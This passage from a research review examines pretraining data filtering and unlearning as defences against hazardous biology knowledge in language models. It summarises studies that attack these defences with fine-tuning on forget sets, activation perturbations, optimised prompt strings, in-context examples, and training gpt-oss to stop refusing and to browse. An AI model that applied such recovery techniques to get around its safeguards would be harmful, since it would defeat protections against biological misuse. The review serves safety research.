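Every model in the study has the same architecture and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web pages. The other 50 billion were for annealing, a final stage of training on a richer mixture, which was half web pages and half mostly academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer exercises. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual because filtering would make little difference to a model that would have learned little biology anyway. They trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions and used the rest of their budget for filtering. Each run took about five days on 128 GPUs.

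O'Brien and colleagues filtered the web documents and the annealing documents separately. For the strictest model, they removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. For the "weakly filtered" model, they did the same with the web documents but used the classifier to review the flagged annealing documents, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. This was still cautious, because the classifier removed any document it gave more than about a 1% chance of being a match. The filtered models trained on the remaining text for slightly more than one pass, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

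O'Brien and colleagues also trained the other two combinations:

| Filter on web text | Filter on annealing text | Cloze score, WMDP biology | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 25.2% | 56.2% |

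With 1,076 cloze questions, chance typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.3 points, so none of the filtered models scores clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the differences between the filters are also about that size. Filtering hardly reduced general ability, and three of the four filtered models average slightly higher on it than the unfiltered one.

### 305 million tokens on the removed subject

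O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget set, a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. Each run went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They attacked each model this way four times, twice by changing all its weights and twice by training small adapters.

The papers suit the test unusually well. They include the ones the question writers used, so the fine-tuning text probably contains many of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues had also drawn their blocklist from this collection, so the filter had removed this kind of text.

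Even so, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than any other model in the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues report that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training defences. They describe this as "substantial resistance", since the filtered models could still learn the subject, but slowly. The tenfold figure doesn't show how much the models had learned by the end of fine-tuning, and the paper charts their scores over the run without listing the final values.

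O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 160,000 examples, counting repeats. According to the figures they collected, earlier attempts to restore this kind of biology knowledge used at most 64,000, so their attack was 2.5 times as large as the largest earlier one.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this much fine-tuning a high bar for an attacker. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They see the fine-tuning text as the obstacle. Based on WMDP's cost, they suggest that good data on a dangerous subject could require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. That estimate is loose. The $200,000 spent on WMDP includes writing and checking exam questions, which an attacker could skip. However, WMDP is a fairly harmless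 stand-in, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works.

Part of the resistance may also come from the model's limited capability rather than the filter. A 6.9-billion-parameter model with modest training learns little from seeing a paper twice, and a more capable model would probably learn more. The comparison with the unfiltered model controls for this at only one model size.

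O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models by disturbing their activations, without changing any weights. They tuned the disturbance on 32 practice questions until it pushed a model towards correct answers, then used it on the test questions. Against the filtered models, this worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. Stored facts should have shown up in both formats, so they guess that the disturbance brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests.

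Filtered models that also went through circuit breaking resisted the activation attack better and resisted prompts containing 16 solved practice questions. Circuit breaking made little difference against fine-tuning, and no combination of defenses resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then also put the answer in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but not filtering. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and a company that did so with a circuit-broken model could remove the protection without knowing it. An attacker could also remove it with unrelated text, which is free, but would need text on the hazardous subject to restore the knowledge in a filtered model. If good text on that subject is scarce and expensive, this scarcity therefore protects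 only filtered models.

### Adding false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false facts in addition to withholding the true ones. A model that holds false facts might be even harder to teach than one that merely lacks the true ones, and Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that they could change a model's beliefs by training it on made-up documents.

Researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the forget set in two ways. In one version, it replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a layperson would find plausible. In the other, it added so much school-level cell biology that the text was close to nonsense. The researchers then mixed each version into the annealing data of a strictly filtered model.

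The false documents helped little. On multiple-choice tests, the models seemed to learn the subject slightly more slowly during fine-tuning. On the other tests, the false documents gave no improvement over filtering alone and often raised a model's score.

False text can't teach true facts, so something else must explain the higher scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten papers taught the models the field's vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the test. They also blame the fact that Claude rewrote each paper separately, without a shared false story. If it did the same for Oda Lindqvist, the invented mapmaker, one article would give her birthplace as Bergen, another as Riga and a third as an invented town, and nothing in the articles would lead a model trained on all three to favour one birthplace. A consistent set of false documents might still work, but somebody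 would have to design it.

### Facts and attitudes

Filtering protects against some kinds of unwanted behaviour better than others. In 2025, two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and both found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two 1.7-billion-parameter models from this work, one filtered and one unfiltered, on 3,900 examples of complying with harmful requests. The filtered model resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and was much easier to steer with examples in the prompt.

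They explain the difference by where each behaviour comes from. A precise scientific fact appears in a small part of the training data, and a model that never trained on that part has no other source for it. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, requires no special information, so a model can pick it up from almost any text or from a few examples. This is still a hypothesis, and the supporting test used small models. If it is right, a filter should work best on knowledge that the remaining data can't supply.

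### How compute slowdown works

Rathi and Radford approached the same question with many small models instead of a few larger ones. They trained series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filters for medical text, and compared them by compute slowdown: the filtered model's training compute divided by what an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. (Their appendix prints the fraction the other way up, which would turn 7,000 into 1/7,000.)

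In this example with invented numbers, the removed subject is the history of maps. Unfiltered models reach a loss of 5.0 on texts about maps with 1 unit of compute, 4.0 with 10 units, 3.2 with 100 and 2.56 with 1,000. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 4.0. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000/10, or 100-fold. If the filtered model's loss is 4.47 instead, no unfiltered model matches it exactly. On a plot with logarithmic scales, 4.47 lies halfway between 5.0 and 4.0, which corresponds to about 3.2 units of compute and a slowdown of roughly 316-fold.

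The slowdown grows with scale because extra compute improves filtered models less than unfiltered ones on the removed subject. In the example, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the unfiltered models' loss by a fifth. If it cut the filtered models' loss by only a tenth, they would fall further behind with each increase.

Medical text is spread across most of the training documents, which explains much of the gap between the 7,000-fold slowdown for token removal and the 30-fold slowdown for document filtering. According to the paper's classifier, about 77% of the documents contain some medical tokens, and 37% are more than a tenth medical. The document filter flags 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those are medical, so it removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves many medical passages in the documents it keeps.

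The slowdown is clearly very large, but the figure of 7,000 may be inexact. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, and a factor of 7,000 is nearly four orders of magnitude. The matching unfiltered model would then be smaller than any they trained, and the figure would depend on extrapolating beyond their data.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the models' answers to ordinary health questions and rated the token-filtered models' answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as "a lack of heat". The document-filtered model made a similar mistake and gave temperatures in Fahrenheit.

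A test on the smallest models suggests that token-filtered models lack some distinctions within medicine. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell medical text from other text, and these worked nearly as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. Probes for telling neurology from infectious disease did substantially worse on the token-filtered models. Those models had something like a category for unfamiliar medical words, with few distinctions inside it.

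The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal could still be trained to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Relearning medicine

A slowdown in pretraining does not tell an attacker what it costs to put the subject back. To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. They picked the training settings that got each model there fastest, and they included an unfiltered model treated with RMU for comparison. At 1.8 billion parameters, the fine-tuning text needed was as follows:

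| Treatment | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

A filter that makes pretraining 7,000 times less efficient on medicine makes the fine-tuning attack take 13 times longer than RMU does. The second number is closer to what an attacker faces, because a filtered model has already learned English, scientific prose and a good deal of biology, and the attacker only has to add the missing part.

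In this test, the RMU model's loss on medical text starts about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but it drops steeply within a couple of steps. The filtered models improve gradually, as one would expect if they were learning the material for the first time.

Rathi and Radford found that document filtering had only a 1.5-fold advantage over RMU, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported more than a tenfold advantage over post-training defences. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed text against wrongly removed text. Rathi and Radford also filtered medicine, a far broader subject than the biology tested by WMDP, so more of it survives in documents about other subjects.

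The two studies also measure relearning differently. Rathi and Radford stop fine-tuning when the model predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered model does. Some of that improvement comes from adapting to the style of medical papers, which a model can do without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues test the model on specific facts, which take longer to learn. A document filter could therefore look weak by the first measure and strong by the second.

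### Two trends in opposite directions

Rathi and Radford found that compute slowdown rises with model size, which suggests that filtering works better on larger models. But they also found that the fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering falls with size as a share of pretraining compute.

As an invented example, suppose a small filtered model trains on 1 billion tokens and relearns its missing subject from 50 million, or 5%. A model ten times as large trains on 10 billion tokens and relearns the subject from 200 million, or 2%. The attacker needs four times as much text for the larger model, but less relative to the amount used in the original training. Both trends can hold at once because the slowdown is measured against an unfiltered model, whereas the fine-tuning share is measured against the filtered model's original training.

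As models grow, the relative amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the hazardous knowledge falls under every method tested. It falls more steeply for RMU than for filtering, so the gap between the two widens. This favours filtering for a developer choosing between them, but the decline under every method matters more to someone asking whether a filtered model will still lack the knowledge after its release.

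### Text that slips through

All of this depends on the filter catching most of what it should. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford built differs from their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. They also randomly reversed increasing shares of its decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering considerably less effective, and further increases did less additional damage.

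A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with much harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In experiments with models up to 521 million parameters, this brought the models closer to the goal of being ignorant of the unwanted subject but capable in the others, but it also lowered performance on all subjects.

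Filtering also works better when it starts early in training. When Rathi and Radford delayed it until 40% of training was over, it became about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the data for the final stages would therefore lose much of the benefit.

They warn that models much larger than theirs might be capable enough to acquire dangerous abilities from the few samples that get past a filter, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Filtering would then become more effective as models grow to a certain size, and less effective beyond it. They ask for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

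A high catch rate is only partly reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of relevant documents, which still leaves 20,000 out of every million. Small models gain little from that many documents, but experiments at 1.8 and 6.9 billion parameters don't show how much a far larger model would gain.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month as O'Brien and colleagues, a team at Anthropic published a filtering experiment aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on everything and the other on data that a classifier had cleared. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP questions and the filtered one 30.8%, so the drop in plain accuracy was 2.9 points. The larger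 figure comes from subtracting the 25% that guessing would score:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's lead over chance is a third smaller than the unfiltered model's lead of 8.7 points. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41% if both scores are off by the full margin in opposite directions.

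The same formula gives a reduction of about 44% for O'Brien and colleagues' most strictly filtered model on their repaired multiple-choice questions, where the score fell from 43% to about 35%. It gives 100% on the cloze questions, so the apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the test format. If part of the 5.8 points that remain in Anthropic's model comes from patterns in the answer options, 33% understates the filter's effect. But the unfiltered model scored so low on this measure that the test could hardly have shown a large effect.

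Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in testing but badly in use. They compared six ways of spotting harmful text, using documents a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, ahead of a much smaller model they had trained for the task. But when they added Claude as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. Real web pages differ from made-up test documents, and the researchers suspect that harm is hard to define in a short instruction. They chose the small classifier on its own, which left performance on prose, code and general knowledge about the same.

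The researchers did not try to fine-tune the knowledge back in and leave that to future work. Their result shows that filtering lowered the score in a company's own training pipeline, but not how long the effect would last.

### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on an outside classifier to determine what a model may learn. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method that relies less on the classifier in *Gradient Routing* (2024), and Shilov and colleagues developed it for language models in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). With this method, the developer keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights it can change.

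To make the birthplace of the mapmaker Lindqvist removable, the developer would set aside a small part of the network. Whenever the training program reached a passage labelled as being about Lindqvist, it would mask the gradients so that only the weights in that part changed. The rest of the network would learn from everything else. After training, the developer would delete that part, which should remove the model's knowledge of her birthplace.

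Gradient routing is attractive because it may handle passages that nobody labelled. If a filter misses an unlabelled sentence about Turku, the whole network learns from it. With gradient routing, the part of the network set aside already responds to Lindqvist's name by the time the sentence appears, so much of the learning may happen there. Rathi and Radford describe this as the promise of the approach, since a model could in principle extend rough labels by itself, which would address their own worry about samples that slip through.

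Training a model on the unwanted text and then deleting the part meant to store that knowledge carries a risk that filtering avoids. Some of the knowledge may remain elsewhere in the model, suppressed rather than removed. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would show whether that had happened.

### A genome model that recovered quickly

The strongest challenge to filtering comes from Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left data on viruses that infect humans out of its training set. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarise a study in which they and others tried to restore what the filter had removed.

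According to this summary, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on a small set of related viruses, which took less than an hour on one GPU. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Within 50 steps, perplexity had also improved on the excluded kind of virus. By the end, the model predicted the excluded sequences about as well as harmless ones of a sort it had trained on.

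They also report that the model had some of the ability without any fine-tuning. A linear probe on its hidden layers predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM2-650M, a model trained without such a filter.

The capability recovered through fine-tuning was weak. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual mutation effects, where 1 is perfect, and call this far too low for reliable misuse. At that level, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Their data on the severity of viral disease covered only influenza A, and they did not test other virus families.

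The comparison with ESM2 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ESM2 performs poorly and is easy to match. ESM2 is a different model trained on different data, so its performance doesn't indicate how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues had a proper control for this, because they trained the same model on unfiltered data. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success does not prove that the model had stored anything about the excluded viruses. General regularities of biological sequences, learned from other organisms, might be enough for a weak prediction.

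That possibility may explain why Evo 2 recovered in 50 steps while the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning for thousands. Suppose a developer removes all Danish text from a language model's training data but keeps the Norwegian and Swedish. If the model is later fine-tuned on Danish, it will soon learn to predict the language, because the three languages share much of their grammar and vocabulary. But it will not learn where a particular Danish mapmaker was born until it is trained on a text that gives the place. The Evo 2 study measured something like the ability to predict Danish, while WMDP tests something more like knowledge of the birthplace.

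On this reading, the two results are compatible, and both fit the idea that filtering works for knowledge that the remaining data can't supply. But the studies differ in their data, attacks and measures, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Practical know-how probably falls between knowledge that the remaining data can supply, such as grammar, and knowledge that it can't, such as a person's birthplace. A benchmark of factual questions like WMDP is poorly suited to determining where it falls.

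## Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through search

Filtering and unlearning both affect a model's weights, but a model can also learn from its prompt. If a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar card game, a capable model can usually play a hand straight away. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because of it, someone who has a text on the removed subject may not need to fine-tune the model.

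### Tigers and zebras

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue from this ability that removing knowledge from a model can't determine what it can do. They distinguish two reasons for unlearning. If someone asks a company to erase their personal records, the company succeeds when its new model matches one that never saw the records. That standard is too weak if a developer wants a model to be unable to help with something dangerous, because even a model that never saw the dangerous text may be able to help once a user explains what is wanted.

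Their harmless example is a model that starts with six basic properties of animals and builds three concepts from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer forbids all talk of tigers and removes that concept perfectly, "big" and "striped" still have to stay because the zebra concept depends on them, and "cat" stays because cats are not forbidden. A user can then explain in one sentence that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

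In symbols, with $M$ for the original model, $\hat{M}$ for the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ for the forbidden questions, the claim is that some prompt exists for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, the unlearned model gives about the same answers as the original model does without that prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Their definition includes knowledge the model never had, so the argument applies to data filtering as much as to unlearning.

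They conclude that a developer also has to check the model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They doubt that these checks can catch everything, since the harm in a request often depends on its context and a user can split one harmful request into several harmless ones. They are more pessimistic about open-weight models, because users run these on their own computers and can leave the checks out. They also consider teaching a model that certain subjects are off limits, but this requires the developer to foresee each misuse, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

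Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they concede that models can't do every task from a description alone. They also don't show where the description would come from, since a user who can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat already knows what a tiger is.

How much this matters depends on how much the user has to supply and how much the model can infer from it. Given the one-sentence definition, the model might work out from what it knows about cats and large animals that a tiger stalks its prey and needs a lot of meat. But if the missing knowledge is a long table of measurements that can't be derived from anything else, the user has to supply the whole table, and the model adds little. Shumailov and colleagues raise a related question when they ask who is responsible if a small, harmless addition leads a model to a harmful conclusion, but they leave it open.

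### Can the models use what they are given?

O'Brien and colleagues checked the argument's main premise with an open-book test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each of the test's 1,000 questions from the abstract of a paper in the WMDP biology forget set. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, while a layperson should find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. So filtered models can still read about the removed subject. The test can't show much more than that, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. A filtered model might be much worse at applying a passage to a new problem.

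Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject, did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. This makes sense because the scrambling depends on what the text is about, and a pasted abstract is on the same subject as the question. Fine-tuning removes this protection too, so no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together.

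Many unlearning methods also seem to make models worse at using the removed facts when the prompt supplies them, usually unintentionally. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on facts about fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They asked each unlearned model about the removed facts, first without help and then with the correct answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. In one example, the prompt included the fact that an author grew up in Karachi, but a model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo. The RMU model produced a string of meaningless syllables.

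Peng and colleagues blame the forget loss, which penalizes the model for producing certain content whether the model recalls it or repeats it from the prompt. UNDIAL, a method that trains the model towards different answers instead of only penalizing the old ones, did less damage to the model's ability to use information in the prompt, but it also removed the knowledge less thoroughly.

Their remedy is a third term in the training objective, next to the forget loss and the retain loss:

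$$\mathcal{C} = \text{mean over forget questions of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $c$ is a passage that answers it, $p_\theta$ is the model under treatment and $p_0$ is the untouched original. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term is therefore small when the unlearned model, given the passage, responds as the original would have done. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and these are the scores with the passage in the prompt:

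| Method | Gemma-2B-IT | Gemma-2B-IT, with the new term | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| UNDIAL | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Without the passage, the RMU models still scored only 0.01, while the NPO scores rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. Unlearning with NPO was therefore slightly less effective than before.

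The premise of *UnUnlearning* therefore holds for filtered models but often fails for unlearned ones, unless the developer adds another term to the training objective. Whether to add it depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Peng and colleagues are concerned with copyrighted chapters and personal records, which a user may have every right to paste into a prompt. A developer worried about hazardous biology might prefer a model that can't use such information even when it is in the prompt. The results may also not carry over to hazardous biology, because the models learned TOFU's facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

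### Two remarks on what supplied text adds

In a footnote about their open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues say that a model with a search tool probably adds little, because the person could use the same search tool without the model. This is convincing when the answer is a single fact on a web page, but less so when the person wouldn't understand the page or would need to combine information from a dozen pages.

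This weakness could also be useful to a company that hosts its own model. It could filter dual-use biology out of the training data, keep it in a separate database and connect the model to the database only for users it trusts. Other users would get a model that never learned the material. The company couldn't use circuit breaking on the same subject, because that would stop the model from reading the database for trusted users as well. The plan also depends on the company controlling access, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

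### Reading, reminding and combining

A passage in the prompt can improve a model's answers in at least three ways. The simplest is reading, in which the model copies the answer from the prompt. For example, if the prompt states that Oda Lindqvist, the invented mapmaker, was born in Turku, the model can repeat this when asked for her birthplace.

In the second case, the prompt describes her maps and her training but never says where she was born, and the model answers "Turku" anyway. The prompt has helped the model retrieve something already in its weights. This can happen only in a model whose knowledge was suppressed, so such a prompt should not help a filtered model if the filter worked.

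In the third case, the model combines new information from the prompt with a skill it already has. Suppose the prompt explains how Lindqvist converted distances on her maps, and the user asks how far apart two towns are on one of them. The model has to work out the answer using arithmetic it already knows, because the answer appears neither in the prompt nor in anything the model once learned about her. This case comes closest to what Shumailov and colleagues worry about, and it is the hardest of the three to test, because the questions must require both the text and the skill.

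One way to tell the three apart is to give the same prompts to an unlearned model and to a model that was never trained on the subject. Reading and combining should help both models, as long as the unlearned one can still process the text. Reminding should help only the unlearned model.

Most of the tests so far concern reading information in the prompt. Peng and colleagues went slightly further with one example, in which the passage gave an author's given name, middle name and surname separately and the question asked for the full name. RMU with the added term answered correctly and plain RMU didn't. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), models that had unlearned an algorithm used explicit hints about it well, sometimes better than the original model did. This suggests that they can combine information, though a hint can also remind a model of what it had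 unlearned.

### Context that moves closer to the removed subject

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) ran the most systematic test of reminding. They put solved questions before each WMDP question and varied how close these were to the removed subject. The most distant were school and college-level general biology questions from MMLU. The next closest were 100 safe, expert-level questions on neighbouring topics, which a language model wrote for the study. The closest were other WMDP questions.

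One would expect closer context to help more, since it says more about the subject. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions for Zephyr-7B:

| Unlearning method | No context | General biology | Neighbouring topics | Other WMDP questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.9% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 39.7% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 28.6% | 24.4% | 24.9% |
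| NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 28.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

For four of the five methods, no kind of context improved accuracy, and most lowered it. ELM was the exception, but context closer to the test questions helped less, not more. General biology recovered most of the lost accuracy, and WMDP questions recovered the least. The order was the same for ELM on Llama 3 8B, but the differences were smaller. General biology raised the score from 33.2% to 39.1%, and other WMDP questions lowered it to 29.6%.

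The model can't have been getting answers from the solved questions, because those from WMDP should then have helped the most, and they didn't. The solved questions seem much more likely to have brought out knowledge the model still had, and the way ELM works suggests a reason. ELM trains a model to answer questions on the removed subject like a novice instead of an expert. A series of correctly answered biology questions may push the model back towards answering like an expert, as long as the questions are far enough from the removed subject not to trigger the novice behaviour themselves. Diamant and colleagues don't test this explanation.

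However, their results on safe questions about neighbouring topics do fit it. The original Zephyr-7B answered 98 of the 100 safe biology questions correctly, and ELM cut that to 28, about the level of guessing. With a handful of other safe questions placed before each one as examples, the ELM model got 93 right, which largely reversed the drop.

The flat scores for the other methods are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. With NPO, Zephyr-7B got 315 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions right with each of the three kinds of context, and with SimNPO, Llama 3 8B got exactly 314 right all three times. A model that always picked the same letter would produce constant totals like these. On the safe questions, several models fell to exactly 25 out of 100 when given context, including the SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B, which had scored 67 without any. These models seem to have stopped processing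 the questions.

Another of their attacks confirms that the knowledge had survived. They used the weights of both the unlearned and the original model to search automatically for a string of text that would make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. Putting such a string before the questions raised the score of the SimNPO version of Llama 3 8B from 26.1% to 60.1% and that of the OrthoGrad version from 27.4% to 62.5%, compared with 69.1% for the original. The attack left the weights unchanged, and one string can't hold the answers to more than a thousand questions. A tester who had tried only solved questions as context would have concluded that both models had lost their knowledge of biology.

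Llama 3 8B with RMU resisted this attack, reaching only 28.1%. But its general biology score had also dropped from the original model's 74.7% to 37.9%, so here the resistant model was also badly damaged.

Two smaller results differ on whether prompting can recover unlearned knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt did not bring back what Yi-6B had unlearned, while fine-tuning returned the model to within a point of its original score. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the right key words in a prompt recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling repeated answers did. Whether such reminders work seems to depend a good deal on their form and on how the model was unlearned.

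Diamant and colleagues also show how easily a model that reads the answer in its prompt can be confused with one that the prompt reminds of something it still knows. They tried an attack in which one language model writes prompts to draw out another's knowledge, but dropped it because the prompts kept revealing the answers. They could catch answers that were stated outright, but not subtler hints. For example, if a prompt about Lindqvist mentions her childhood on the Finnish coast, and the options are Turku, Bergen, Riga and Gdańsk, a model can choose correctly just by knowing that Turku is in Finland.

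### Search tools and agents

In all these tests, the researchers chose the text given to the model. A model with a search tool has to choose search terms, recognise a relevant paper among irrelevant ones and decide what to believe when sources disagree. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have given a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart the same live search tool.

The closest evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Before the release, the team tried to estimate how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The team then trained the model further to stop refusing requests, do better at biology and browse the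 web while working on a problem.

The model improved substantially on many biology tests, and the team attributes most of the improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

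Reading answers off the web probably explains only part of this. For one test of laboratory procedures, the team blocked websites that contained the answers, and another test used procedures that experts wrote down from their own work and that aren't available online.

Browsing barely helped the model on cybersecurity tasks. It didn't try to search in 74% of cases, and a search found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early. Search can supply missing facts, but these tasks needed skills the model had not mastered.

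The study has three problems as a test of filtering. There is no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare with. The team added browsing and further biology training together, so the effect of browsing alone is unknown. And the reduction in biology data may have removed little that mattered, because o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, did no better on biology. Wallace and colleagues think that training gpt-oss on the documents that were filtered out might make it even more capable.

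O'Brien and colleagues' models come in filtered and unfiltered pairs that anyone can download. But the models are small and not trained to follow instructions or use tools, so they would make poor search agents with or without the filter.

A filtered model might be worse at searching as well as at answering. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, and a model with that problem could easily pick the wrong paper. A more capable model could perhaps compensate by looking up each unfamiliar term, which would take time but require no expertise from the user. If so, O'Brien and colleagues' remark that people could just as well search for themselves would hold only for people who can work through unfamiliar terms in the same way.

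## Deducing removed facts from facts that were kept

A model can sometimes deduce a removed fact from facts it kept, without fine-tuning or a helpful prompt. For example, anyone who knows that Ron and Ginny Weasley are both children of Arthur and Molly can work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Most unlearning methods target only a given list of facts and leave in place the other facts that imply them.

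### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this problem into a definition. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so that (Camila, husband, Xavier) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. The set $K$ holds the facts the model knows, $R$ holds the rules for deducing new facts, and $U$ holds the facts that an unlearning method removes. The deductive closure, written $\Omega(K, R)$, contains $K$ and everything the rules can produce from it in any number of steps. A method deeply unlearns a target fact $k$ if

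$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

After unlearning, the target fact must not follow from the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if a method removes the target but the remaining facts still imply it.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila's child is Wyatt. The model also knows four other facts:

1. Camila's husband is Xavier.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
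3. Wyatt's sister is Nora.
4. Nora's mother is Camila.

There are two rules. If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. If Y's sister is Z and Z's mother is X, then X's child is Y. (The rules ignore stepchildren and half-sisters.)

Deleting only the target is not enough, because it still follows from facts 1 and 2 by the first rule. Deleting fact 2 as well leaves the target deducible from facts 3 and 4 by the second rule. The developer has to delete the target and one fact from each pair, which can be done in four ways: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. Each of these sets is minimal, meaning that restoring any one of its facts makes the target deducible again.

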